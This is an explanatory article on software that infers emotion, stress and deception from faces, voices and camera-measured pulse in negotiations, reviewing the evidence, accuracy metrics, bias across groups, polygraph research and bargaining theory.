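# AI That Reads Emotional and Physiological Tells in Negotiation: Evidence, Risks and Law

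## What is a tell, and how would a machine read one?

A tell is an involuntary or unguarded sign in a person's face, voice, body or physiology that carries information they would rather keep private. The word comes from poker, where an opponent's nerves may be a clue to their cards. Negotiators, interrogators and salespeople also look for tells, and software can now do the same. Emotion recognition software infers a person's emotional state from their face, voice, physiology or words. Deception detection software classifies a statement, or a person, as truthful or deceptive. A bargainer usually wants to know what the other side will settle for, which is different from both their emotional state and their truthfulness.

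For example, a buyer for a small chain of bakeries might be negotiating for a second-hand oven on a video call. The seller asks for $48,000. The buyer's eyebrows go up, their lips press together, and they reply in a slightly higher pitch than before that this is over budget. Software on the seller's computer tracks these changes and estimates that the buyer's pulse rose from 72 beats a minute before the price to 84 after it. It then displays "stressed, likely to accept" beside the buyer's picture.

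### From the camera to the private fact

The software makes five inferences to get from the camera to that line of text. It goes from the sensor's output to a measured signal, from the signal to a bodily state or an expression, from there to an emotion, from the emotion to its cause, and from the cause to a private fact such as a lie, a price limit or an intention to walk away. The polygraph, which records blood pressure, sweating and breathing during questioning, depends on a similar series of steps. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US review of the science, calls this series a "chain of inference" and holds that the test is only as valid as the evidence for all of its links.

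The pulse reading itself may be wrong. The software uses an ordinary camera to estimate the pulse from tiny colour changes in the face, a method called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG). If a poor connection breaks up the picture, the jump from 72 to 84 may come from noise in the video rather than a change in the buyer's heart rate.

The buyer's pulse may also have risen because they had just finished a large coffee. Polygraph examiners compare a person's response to one question only with that person's responses to other questions, because people differ too much in their resting levels and reactivity for the size of a single response to mean anything. The National Research Council says temporary conditions such as sleeplessness and drugs could upset a test, but only if they affect some answers more than others. Coffee that raised the pulse evenly throughout the call would therefore cancel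 out, but its effect could be mistaken for a reaction to the price if it took hold just as the seller named it.

Suppose the buyer's body did react to the price. The software then has a reading of arousal, meaning how activated the person is, but not of valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. A buyer who had expected to hear $60,000 might be delighted. The face seems to offer a way out, but a smile is a movement and happiness is a guess about what lies behind it. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, call such a guess a reverse inference: the observer sees the smile and wants the probability that the person is happy. They set four conditions for it:

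- **Reliability:** people who feel the emotion make the movement often enough.
- **Specificity:** they do not make it just as often in other states.
- **Generalizability:** the link holds in other situations and among other kinds of people.
- **Validity:** the person really is in the emotional state that the observer infers, which is hard to establish because nobody can observe the state directly.

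If the buyer also presses their lips together when doing sums, the movement does not meet the specificity condition. Until a movement meets all four conditions, Barrett and colleagues recommend plain descriptions such as "smile" or "scowl". Researchers who code facial action units similarly record which muscles moved without assigning a meaning to the movement.

Even if the software is right that the buyer is afraid, its reading does not show why. The buyer may fear the price, or may fear that the seller will not believe a true remark about the budget. The National Research Council warns that a person who expects to be falsely accused could show large, repeatable responses that look just like a liar's. Taking a truthful person's fear as a sign of lying is what psychologists call the Othello error, after Shakespeare's character, who takes his wife's distress as proof of her guilt. An alarming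 message from the bank on the buyer's second screen would have the same effect on the pulse, and the seller's software cannot see that screen.

Even if a system correctly identifies what caused a reaction, it can still be wrong about what the person will do next. A buyer alarmed by the price might be able to go to $52,000 and hate coming so close to that limit, or might be unable to go above $45,000 and be about to end the call. Both buyers could show the same face and pulse, so a system that reads those signals as "likely to accept" would be badly wrong about the second.

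Small errors add up along such a chain. If each of the five steps were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right only about 59% of the time.

A developer can avoid naming the steps by training a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, directly on recordings of buyers labelled with what each buyer did next. No one then has to decide whether pressed lips mean anger. But the classifier may have learned a pattern that holds only for those buyers, those cameras and that kind of sale. Similarly, the National Research Council says that when a test scores well in experiments where volunteers lie about a mock crime, this shows only that it works for similar people in similar situations. Confidence about anyone else requires either a well-supported theory of why the test works or more testing. For software, the relevant check is a cross-domain test,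 which uses recordings from a different setting than the training recordings.

### Stress, emotion, deception and intention

Products and studies in this field try to detect four different things: stress, emotion, deception and intention. A reading of one is easily mistaken for a reading of another. Stress is a response to pressure from any source. Emotion is more specific, and a fast pulse can accompany fear, anger or excitement. Deception is an act, and it need not come with any particular feeling. A survey chapter from the National Academies Press quotes a definition of lying as "the conscious alteration of information a person believes to be true", with the aim of changing what someone else thinks. By that definition, a person can lie calmly, and neither a trembling witness who tells the truth nor a buyer who misremembers the budget is lying. Intention concerns what a person is going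 to do. It may not exist yet when the software takes its reading, because the buyer may still be deciding.

The targets also differ in how researchers can check a reading. A researcher checking a claim about emotion mostly has to ask the person. A researcher checking a claim of deception needs to know both the facts and what the speaker believed. An intention to accept is easier to check, because the researcher can wait and see whether the buyer signs. A system's good score on one target is no reason to trust its readings of the others.

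Catching a lie also doesn't necessarily tell a bargainer the truth. *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, by the psychologists Ekman and Friesen (1969), distinguishes deception clues, which show that a person is hiding something, from leakage, which reveals what they are hiding. If the bakery's buyer claims a limit of $45,000 and their voice shows that this is untrue, the seller has a deception clue, but the real limit could be $46,000 or $60,000. The seller needs leakage of the real limit to set a price.

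### Why a bargainer keeps a price private

That limit is the buyer's reservation price, the highest price the buyer would accept. A seller's reservation price is the lowest the seller would accept. Each depends on the best option the party has if the talks fail, which negotiation teachers call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. *Price Negotiation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, advises buyers to work out their reservation price from that alternative. A bakery with a firm offer of a similar oven for $52,000 has no reason to pay more than $52,000 for this one.

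If the seller would accept $40,000 or more and the buyer would pay up to $52,000, any price between those limits leaves both better off than no deal. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, calls the distance between the two limits the bargaining range. If it is negative, they can't settle unless one of them changes their limit. Here it is $12,000, and each side wants a price as close as possible to the other's limit. A seller who knew the buyer's limit could ask for $51,500 and refuse to go lower.

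The economist Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, uses a small example to show why people hide their eagerness. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its owner, and either $100 or $20 to a possible buyer. Each side's two values are equally likely, and each side knows only its own. Both report their values to a mediator, who recommends a sale at the midpoint whenever the buyer's value is higher. An owner who values the object at $0 and admits it will sell for $10 or $50, depending on the buyer, for an expected profit of $30. If the same owner claims a value of $80, the low-value buyer won't buy, but the high-value buyer will pay $90, which raises the expected profit to $45. A buyer who values the object at $100 has a similar incentive to claim $20. If both bluff, there is no sale, even though the object is worth nothing to its owner and $100 to the buyer.

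Myerson then finds rules under which neither party gains by bluffing. Two eager parties always trade, at $50. If only one is eager, the trade goes ahead five times in six, at the reluctant party's limit. But these rules work only if neither party knows whether the other is eager. An eager owner who learned that the buyer was eager too would do better to feign reluctance, because a five-in-six chance of $80 is worth about $67 on average, more than a certain $50. A dependable tell would reveal the buyer's eagerness, and if the owner then feigned reluctance, a sale that both sides wanted would fall through one time in six.

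The same difficulty arises under other rules. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that when the two private values are independent and can fall anywhere in overlapping ranges, no procedure that both sides would willingly join can complete every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. If each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does. In principle, accurate readings of both sides could therefore save some deals that bluffing now prevents, but readings of only one side mainly help whoever holds them get a larger share.

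### How to score a classifier

Suppose the software on the seller's computer flags buyers who lie about their budget, and someone tests it on 200 calls where the truth is known. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged as lying | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer lied | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Buyer told the truth | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all judgments that the software gets right, here 150 out of 200 (70 liars and 80 truthful buyers), or 75%. The 20 truthful buyers it flags are false positives, and the 30 liars it misses are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of liars caught, here 70%, and specificity is the share of truthful buyers not flagged, here 80%.

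Accuracy alone can mislead. If only 10 of the 200 buyers had lied, a program that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate but would catch no liars. The table also doesn't show how far to trust a flag in ordinary use, because that depends partly on the base rate, the share of people in the group who are lying.

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a person is flagged as lying. A lower threshold catches more liars but also flags more honest people. To compare systems without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful person. Suppose three liars score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three truthful buyers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The liar scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of a liar and a truthful buyer, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and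 perfect separation gives 1.0. The AUC does not determine the right threshold, which depends on which mistake does more harm and to whom.

### Who uses the reading

An AI agent that negotiates on its own can change its offer based on a reading that no person has checked. If the buyer's video freezes and the agent mistakes noise for a pulse, nobody is there to notice. The agent can then repeat the mistake in every negotiation it handles.

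A human negotiator who gets prompts from software can weigh them against everything else they know, or can believe them too readily. The software also changes the task for both sides. Ekman and Friesen describe bargaining as both parties trying to deceive and to detect deception at once. In their analysis, deceiving is hardest for someone who has to do both against an opponent who only has to detect. A seller who uses software to watch the buyer still has a position to protect, but the buyer now also faces a system that only has to detect.

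Institutions that screen people, such as border agencies and employers, sort them into those who pass and those who face further questions or a refusal. They usually do not haggle, and the person being screened often cannot walk away as a buyer can. Screening also tends to start without a specific incident to ask about. The National Research Council notes that the questions then have to be generic, such as whether a person has ever committed sabotage, and that nothing in psychophysiology gives confidence that a test that works for a specific incident will work as well in screening. A seller who trusts a false reading may lose a sale, but a false positive in screening first harms the person flagged.

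## Can machines measure emotion and stress from a face, a voice or a pulse?

Software on a video call can measure how a person's face moves, how their voice sounds and, in good conditions, how fast their heart beats. Engineers can check these measurements against a trained human coder, a sound meter or a finger-clip pulse monitor. Labels such as "angry" or "stressed" come from another model trained to attach them to the measurements, and are much harder to check.

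### Faces

Most research on facial movement uses the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Friesen published in 1978. It divides movements into action units, each corresponding to one muscle or a small group of muscles. Unit 1 raises the inner eyebrows, unit 4 lowers the brows and unit 12 pulls up the lip corners. Coders go through a video frame by frame and note which units are active and how strongly. They train for many weeks. Barrett and colleagues put the agreement between experts at close to .80 for individual units, where 1 is perfect.

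Software does the same job much faster. It finds the face, locates landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and passes the image to a neural network that estimates whether each unit is active, or how intense it is on a scale from 0 to 5. Barrett and colleagues reported in 2019 that such programs matched expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing, posed photographs. In a 2017 competition on less controlled images, 38 programs fell below 83% accuracy and below .65 on F1, which combines the share of a program's detections that are correct with the share of real movements it finds. F1 is more useful than accuracy here because most units are absent from most images, so a program can score high accuracy without detecting any movements.

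Newer tools are better, but facial movements in everyday video are still hard to code. Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026) describe a free toolkit in *OpenAHBU* that outperformed earlier ones in tests on 28 datasets. They say the earlier tools were weak outside the laboratory partly because each function was trained on only one or a few datasets. *AffectFuse* (2026), an entry in a yearly competition on faces filmed in unconstrained conditions, found that ready-made image features worked well for labelling expressions but made little progress on action units, a task dominated by rare movements.

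An expression classifier sorts a face into one of seven or eight categories, such as anger, fear or neutral, without first identifying muscle movements. It usually learns from photographs that people have labelled, so it learns to predict their labels, which may differ from what the person in the photograph felt. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers often confuse how accurately viewers infer an emotion with how viewers respond to an expression, whatever the person showing it feels. A classifier can imitate viewers' responses very well and still be poor at inferring emotions. In 2005, emotion recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry, according to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026). Those percentages can only describe how the painting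 looks, since a painting has no feelings.

Other models estimate valence and arousal, usually as two numbers between −1 and 1. These numbers may not separate fear from anger, as categories do, because both are unpleasant and activated. A frightened buyer and a furious one might both score −0.6 for valence and 0.7 for arousal, although a seller would want to treat them very differently. Categories lose other distinctions, since "happy" covers both quiet relief and delight. The numbers are better suited than categories to tracking gradual change over a conversation.

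The two kinds of output also need different scores. Competitions usually grade categories with F1, and grade valence and arousal with the concordance correlation coefficient, which takes off marks when the estimates have the wrong level or spread:

concordance = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between estimates and labels, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. Suppose a model's estimates correlate perfectly with the labels (r = 1) and both have a standard deviation of 0.3, but every estimate is 0.3 too high. The concordance is then 0.18 / 0.27, or about 0.67. The labels come from people watching the face, so a concordance of 1 would mean that the model agrees perfectly with those people.

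### Voices

When a person speaks, air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate, and the rate of vibration sets the pitch. Tension in the throat can raise it. Software measures pitch and intensity (roughly, loudness) in slices of a few hundredths of a second, then summarises them over a sentence as averages, ranges and slopes. It also measures how fast someone talks, where they pause and how long they take to answer. The software can measure pitch well enough to detect a buyer's voice rising from 110 to 125 vibrations a second when they hear the price. Intensity is less dependable on a call, because leaning towards the microphone makes a voice louder and the calling software adjusts the volume.

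A spectrogram captures more of the sound by showing how much energy the voice has at each frequency from moment to moment. A Mel-spectrogram spaces the frequencies roughly as human hearing does, and a related method, MFCC, condenses the shape of the spectrum at each moment into a short list of numbers. Many current systems instead start with a large speech model such as wav2vec, which is trained on unlabelled recordings to fill in hidden stretches of speech using the surrounding sound. Developers then use a much smaller set of recordings with emotion labels to train a small classifier on the model's internal representation.

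Such a representation carries information about the words, the accent, the speaker and even the microphone, as well as the tone of voice. The extra information can improve the labels, since what people say is often the best guide to how they feel, but it also makes a reading harder to interpret. If the buyer says that the oven is far over budget and the software displays "negative", the label may reflect only the words, which the seller also heard.

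Much of the early work on speech emotion used actors, who read the same neutral sentence in an angry, sad or cheerful voice. Researchers label each of these recordings with the emotion the actor was told to express, and actors try to make that emotion obvious. For ordinary conversation, researchers ask listeners to label the recordings. The listeners often disagree, and many stretches of talk contain weak or mixed feelings. A high score on acted speech is therefore poor evidence that a model can identify the emotions of a buyer who is trying to sound relaxed.

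### Sweat and heartbeats

Electrodermal activity is the usual measure of arousal when researchers can attach sensors to the skin. Two electrodes on the fingers, palm or wrist pass a tiny current, which flows more easily as the sweat glands fill. The nerves that control these glands belong to the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. A sudden noise, a hard question or a pleasant surprise can raise the skin's conductance within a few seconds, on top of a slower drift that depends partly on room temperature. Conductance is a fairly direct measure of arousal but not of valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is.

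Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between one heartbeat and the next. A common measure is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. For intervals of 800, 850 and 790 milliseconds, the differences are 50 and −60, and the result is about 55 milliseconds. Variability tends to fall under stress, but it also changes with breathing, posture, age and fitness. Talking changes a person's breathing, which makes stress harder to measure during a negotiation. An ordinary webcam takes a frame about every 33 milliseconds, so a timing error of even one frame is large compared with a variability of 55 milliseconds.

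Wearable stress detectors combine these signals with skin temperature and movement. In a typical laboratory test, volunteers sit quietly and then give a speech or do mental arithmetic in front of unfriendly judges, and a classifier learns to tell the two periods apart. The researchers label each period by its task rather than by what the volunteers felt, so the classifier may do well partly by telling talking from sitting still. In daily life, the labels usually come from a question wearers answer on their phones a few times a day, and recent exertion, such as climbing stairs, may also affect the signals.

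The results also depend on whether the classifier was trained on data from the same people it is tested on. If researchers train it on some minutes of a person's recording and test it on others, it can learn that this person's resting pulse is 58 and that 75 is high for them. That rule fails on a stranger whose resting pulse is 75. A seller's software has no training data from a new buyer, and often has only a minute of small talk as a baseline, so it has to be tested on people whose data were entirely excluded from training.

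A more basic limitation of contact sensors in bargaining is that the other side would have to agree to wear one. DeGeurin (2025), in *This sticker reads emotions (even the ones you try to hide)*, reported on a stretchy patch about the size of a Band-Aid from researchers at Penn State University, who believe it can detect emotions hidden behind a poker face. A buyer is unlikely to wear one for the seller's benefit, but a camera can measure the buyer's pulse without the buyer's agreement.

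### Getting a pulse from video

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face, and blood absorbs light, green light especially. The skin's colour changes very slightly with every beat, too little for anyone to notice. Mishra (2026), in *SAMA*, describes an rPPG method that has no trained parts, which makes the steps easy to follow:

1. The software picks out the skin pixels in each frame and averages their red, green and blue values.
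2. It combines the three colour traces so that changes affecting all of them alike, such as a passing cloud, largely cancel. Mishra uses two standard formulas and gives more weight to whichever has the clearer rhythm at that moment.
3. A filter removes rhythms slower than 42 or faster than 180 beats a minute.
4. In windows of 10 seconds, the software works out how strongly the signal repeats at each possible heart rate.
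5. It marks down any rate that also appears where there can be no pulse, such as in the brightness of the background or the movement of the frame.
6. It chooses the sequence of heart rates that best fits the strong rhythms without sudden jumps from one second to the next.

The fifth step matters because many everyday movements repeat at about the same rate as a heartbeat. If a buyer taps the desk 80 times a minute and the tapping shakes the laptop, it produces a signal well within the normal range for a pulse.

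Mishra tested the method on 218 recordings of 111 people. With 10-second windows, the average error was about 1 beat a minute on two datasets from webcams and machine-vision cameras. It was 3.1 for people recovering from exercise at high altitude, 9.1 for heart patients in short clips from handheld phones, and 11.0 for phone videos of only two people, with varied light and movement. Across all the 30-second windows, about 95% of the readings were within roughly 18 beats a minute of the true rate. The bakery buyer's jump from 72 to 84 would be convincing if the average error were about 1 beat, but could easily be noise if it were 11.

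Those windows also blur brief reactions. If the buyer's heart speeds up for four seconds after hearing the price and then settles, a 10-second window mixes the reaction with the calmer seconds before and after it. A shorter window would follow the reaction more closely but contain fewer beats, so the estimate would be noisier.

Neural networks can do better than Mishra's method on recordings like the ones they trained on. For one laboratory dataset, Mishra lists published errors of 0.2 to 0.3 beats a minute for networks trained on it, and between about 1 and 13 for networks trained on a different one. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on weak signals in video that tested this loss of accuracy directly. Teams in its heart-rate track trained their models on three datasets and half of a fourth, which contains phone videos with varied skin tones, lighting and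 movement. The organisers first tested the models on the other half. Teams could then adjust their models before a test on a dataset none had trained on, which shows drivers filmed inside cars.

| Team | Average error, familiar dataset (beats a minute) | Correlation | Average error, new in-car dataset (beats a minute) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDMU_ZZU | 3.20 | 0.86 | 17.75 | 0.04 |
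| RPM_HFUT | 6.69 | 0.57 | 10.61 | 0.26 |
| zin_chou | 15.17 | 0.05 | 17.68 | 0.06 |

The winner of the first test came last in the second. Its correlation of 0.04 means its estimates barely indicated which recordings had the faster pulse. Only three teams took part, and a moving car is a harder setting than a desk. But a seller who buys pulse software because of a 3-beat error should ask whose cameras and lighting were used to measure it.

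Video calls also make a pulse harder to measure. Compression saves bandwidth partly by discarding small colour differences that viewers won't miss, which can include the ones that reveal a pulse. *Heartian* (2026), which puts pulse signals into digital avatars, notes that compression and transmission can degrade them. Talking and turning the head, both common on calls, can also interfere. *SkinMap* (2025) reports a method that stays accurate during both by choosing skin areas more carefully and leaving out the mouth and eyes. Other methods failed in the same tests.

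Skin tone also matters, though its effect is not fully settled. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs green light, so darker skin returns less of the useful signal to the sensor. The evidence is mixed even for watches and bands that touch the skin. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026) cites several studies that found larger heart-rate errors in darker skin, and one by Bent and colleagues that found no significant effect across six commercial wearables. Cameras start with a weaker signal because they work at a distance, and Mishra treats their lower accuracy on darker skin as established.

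Better training data may narrow the gap. *A Skin-Tone-Aware Dual-Representation Remote Photoplethysmography Framework for Contactless Respiratory Rate Estimation* (2026), which measures breathing rather than heart rate, reports an average error of 2.91 breaths a minute for the darkest of six skin types after training on two datasets together, comparable with its results for lighter skin. Many researchers can't run such a check. Only two people in Mishra's data had skin-type labels. The error was 5.5 beats a minute for the lighter-skinned person and 10.2 for the darker-skinned one, but two people are too few to separate the effect of skin tone from their other differences. Mishra also found that skin tone can't be reliably judged from uncalibrated video, so an auditor can't simply sort old recordings by how dark the faces look. *A Signal Extraction Approach for Remote Heart Rate Variability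 Assessment* (2026), a driving-simulator study, had only Caucasian participants.

### Do faces show what people feel?

For their 2019 review, Barrett and colleagues examined more than 1,000 published findings to see whether facial movements meet their conditions for a reverse inference. They concluded that the link between facial movements and emotions is too loose to infer an emotion from a face alone. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett said people scowl in about 25% of angry episodes. The rest of the time they might cry, smile or widen their eyes, and they also scowl when they are not angry.

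Similarly, in two field studies in the review, most judo winners did not make the smile that psychologists have long treated as the sign of real joy, one that also raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Only 8 of 55 winners made it in the first study, and 25 of 119 in the second. Whether a fighter was interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy they said they were.

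Bodily signals are no clearer than facial expressions. Barrett and colleagues cite statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments that found no pattern of heart, breathing and sweat changes unique to any one emotion. In anger, for example, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Adding pulse data to facial analysis may therefore improve a system's estimate of arousal without making it much better at identifying the emotion.

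In a later meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, an emotion and its full predicted expression occurred together at a rate of .13, or .23 when they also counted partial expressions. The correlation between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it averaged .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably appear with their predicted expressions.

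*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. It pointed out that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects from earlier social and personality research. It also argued that the meta-analysis had left out relevant studies, such as those of amusement, and that including them would make the association stronger.

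Both sides can be right about the numbers, because an association can be strong by the standards of psychology and still be a poor way to judge one person. Suppose people are angry in 100 of every 1,000 moments of a tense negotiation. They scowl in 25% of those moments, and in 10% of the others because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. Only the 25% comes from research. A camera would record 25 angry scowls and 90 other scowls. A scowl is informative, since it raises the chance of anger from 10% to about 22%, but a seller who treats every scowl as anger will be wrong nearly four times out of five.

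A newer analysis by Barrett and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* estimates that people scowl in 35% of angry episodes in Western studies, slightly more than the earlier estimate, according to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026). In the example above, that would raise the chance that a scowling person is angry to 28%.

Defenders of a stronger link have also used machine learning to study far more faces than human coders could. The psychologists Cowen and Keltner, working with researchers at Google, analysed video clips from around the world and found that cultures share about 70% of the expressions people use in response to different situations, as ScienceBlog reported. People tended to look awed at fireworks and to furrow their brows during martial arts. *Culture shapes how we feel, not how we express* adds people's own reports of what they felt. Researchers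 filmed 7,633 people in 16 countries by webcam as they watched silent, emotional videos in private, and asked them to describe their feelings using 48 categories. When people reported the same feeling, their average expression was very similar across countries, sexes and ages.

This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary or purely local. But it concerns averages, and a negotiator is trying to read one person's face. The average expression of amusement can be the same in two countries even if many amused people in both barely move their faces.

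Researchers who believe in basic emotions can explain that variation. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, which supports Barrett's view, lists the influences they cite, including social rules about what to show, deliberate control of one's feelings, differences in facial muscles and measurement error. On this view, anger has its own expression, but other influences often obscure it. Bargaining gives people strong reasons to control their faces, so even if this account is right, a seller should expect the link between emotion and expression to be weaker in a negotiation than when someone is watching a silent video.

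Better classifiers may not settle the dispute. The 2026 analysis by Barrett and colleagues found that machine-learning models reproduced the assumptions and examples that researchers built into them. For example, a program that has to choose among six emotions will sort its data into those six. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) raised the same worry about brain, body and self-report data, and compared classifiers trained on emotion labels with methods that group the data without labels. Barrett and colleagues recommend testing the same varied data under rival theories, with voice, words and context included.

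### How accurate are the labels?

Accuracy depends heavily on whether the faces are posed. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) reports that software usually labels 50 to 70% of spontaneous expressions correctly, and human observers 15 to 65%. Guessing among six emotions would give about 17%. More than 75% of spontaneous expressions do not match the textbook pattern, which helps to explain why both software and people often mislabel them. The ranges come from different studies, so software would not necessarily beat people on the same recordings.

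Most of the 25 databases of spontaneous faces show people reacting to films, pictures or other material that researchers chose to provoke a feeling. Hardly any of these people had a reason to hide their feelings from someone else, as a negotiator might. The databases range in size from 7 to 358 people. Some researchers labelled the faces with the emotion the material was supposed to cause, while others asked participants what they had felt. Posed faces are also still common in research, and Kim and colleagues found that 84% of recent articles on basic-emotion expressions in the journal *Emotion* used them.

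Current multimodal systems combine face, voice and words. Zhu and colleagues' baseline model for the deception track of SVC 2026 feeds facial action units, gaze, emotion estimates and speech features into one network. The top team in that track added a large language model. The team's software turns facial measurements into phrases such as "clearly active", and the language model then writes an analysis of the person's behaviour and gives scores for mental effort, conflicting emotion and suppression. The analysis may read like an expert's opinion, but its only evidence about the face is the measurements the model received.

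Adding channels helps most when they fail for different reasons. If the buyer's face is in shadow, their voice may still be clear. But an animated answer moves the mouth, changes the pitch and disturbs the pulse reading from the video together, so all three channels can show a change when the buyer has only started talking with more energy.

### Who gets misread?

A system can have a good average score and still fail particular groups. To measure the difference, a tester needs people from each group, recorded in similar conditions, and a dependable record of what they felt. This is difficult with the databases that Kim and colleagues reviewed, because several include participants of only one nationality, such as Turkish, Chinese or Indian, and many consist mainly of young adults. If a model does worse on one database, the cause might be the participants' ages, the lighting or the films they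 watched.

Culture affects how much emotion people show as well as what they show. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* found that spontaneous expressions were broadly similar across cultures, especially for happiness, sadness and fear, but differed in intensity and frequency. People from East Asian groups toned down their expressions more than people from individualist cultures, and one study across 12 countries found more brow-furrowing in the individualist ones. A single threshold for "angry" could therefore miss anger in one group and over-report it in another. The 16-country webcam study found less variation, but its participants watched alone, which gave them less reason to tone down their expressions. It also used a machine-learning model to measure the faces, so any differences the model handled badly could have affected the result.

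People from different cultures can also interpret the same face differently. Barrett and colleagues describe research in which Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea saw threat and anger in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers call fear. A classifier trained on Western annotators' labels would classify that face as fear everywhere.

Emotion classifiers may also misread autistic people. *Mismatching Expressions* tracked many points on the face and found that autistic and non-autistic people differ in how much and how smoothly their faces move, with the direction of the difference depending on the part of the face. Its researchers avoided emotion recognition software because they didn't want a program to assume what the person was feeling. A classifier trained mostly on non-autistic faces has learned the wrong pattern for an autistic buyer, and may read an unfamiliar movement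 as tension or a still face as indifference. The study didn't measure how often such misreadings happen.

Other conditions cause similar problems. Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement, and facial paralysis can make a smile lopsided. A stammer changes the pauses that voice software counts. Some heart medicines limit how far the pulse can rise, and an irregular heartbeat can look like high heart-rate variability. In each case the sensor may work correctly, and the error comes from comparing the person with a norm that does not apply to them.

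### What the software can honestly display

Pulse software can be much more dependable if it withholds low-confidence readings. Mishra's method gives each 10-second window a confidence score. Across all windows, 85% of the estimates were within 5 beats a minute of the true rate. Keeping only the more confident half raised that to 99% and cut the average error from 4.1 beats a minute to 1.4. But the display is then blank half the time, quite possibly when the buyer leans forward to answer.

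Machines can also detect visible facial movement well when the face is lit and turned towards the camera. In 2020 a Canon subsidiary in Beijing fitted its office doors with cameras that opened them in response to a smile, Northeastern Global News reports. The system only needed to detect a smile, so it would also let in an unhappy employee who smiled.

For the oven buyer, a carefully worded display might show "pulse up about 12, brows raised, pitch higher". It is fairly safe to infer arousal from this if the readings are good and the buyer was sitting still. "Stressed by the price" would still be a guess, based on little except the timing.

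## Can machines tell when a person is lying?

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled about 200 studies in which people judged strangers without special equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time on average, recognising 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, largely because people tend to believe what others tell them. Developers of lie-detection software use the 54% as their human baseline, including Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) in *SVC 2025*. This baseline is low, since a program that is right 60% of the time beats it and still misjudges four people in ten.

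One reason for the poor scores is that liars behave much like truth-tellers. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003) reviewed research on 158 possible signs of lying and found that many had no clear link with lying or only a weak one. The typical cue differed between liars and truth-tellers by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.53. Eye contact, which many people watch for, was practically useless. Among the stronger cues that Lin and colleagues list from the review, liars tended to give fewer details, correct themselves less, sound tenser and press their lips together more. The oven buyer's lips were pressed, but many truthful buyers press their lips too.

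The cues were stronger in people who badly wanted others to believe them, especially when the lie protected their self-image rather than their money. A buyer who lies about their budget is mostly protecting money, and may see bluffing as part of the job.

### The polygraph and the concealed-information test

A polygraph measures arousal. No known bodily response occurs only when a person lies, so the examiner must infer lying from the pattern of arousal across questions. In the usual method, the examiner mixes questions about an incident, such as "Did you take the money?", with questions that make most people uneasy, such as whether they have ever lied to someone who trusted them. In theory, a thief reacts more to the question about the money, and an innocent person reacts more to the one about past lies. But an innocent person who is terrified of being blamed for the theft may also react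 more to the question about the money. Voice stress analysis depends on a similar inference from signs of arousal in speech.

The National Research Council reviewed 57 studies of polygraph accuracy for its 2003 report. It concluded that tests about a specific incident can separate liars from truth-tellers at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", if the people tested have not learned how to beat the test. The median AUC in laboratory studies was about 0.86, but the council judged most of the research weak and expected real-world accuracy to be lower.

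The council was much more negative about using the polygraph to screen employees. In its example, 10 spies work among 10,000 employees, and examiners set the threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies. Even with an AUC of 0.90, the test would also flag almost 1,600 loyal employees. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening. It also found no alternative, including voice or face analysis, that had outperformed the polygraph.

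A concealed-information test, also called a guilty knowledge test, checks whether a person recognises a detail that only someone involved would know, rather than whether they are lying. Suppose a burglar stole a green bracelet and the police have kept this out of the news. The examiner asks in turn about a watch, a ring, a green bracelet, a camera and a laptop. An innocent person may be frightened throughout, but has no reason to react most to the bracelet and would do so by chance one time in five. With four such questions, an innocent person's chance of reacting most to the correct detail every time is 1 in 625. The sensors still measure arousal, but the other items show how the same person reacts to items unrelated to the crime. The test fails if innocent people have also heard the details.

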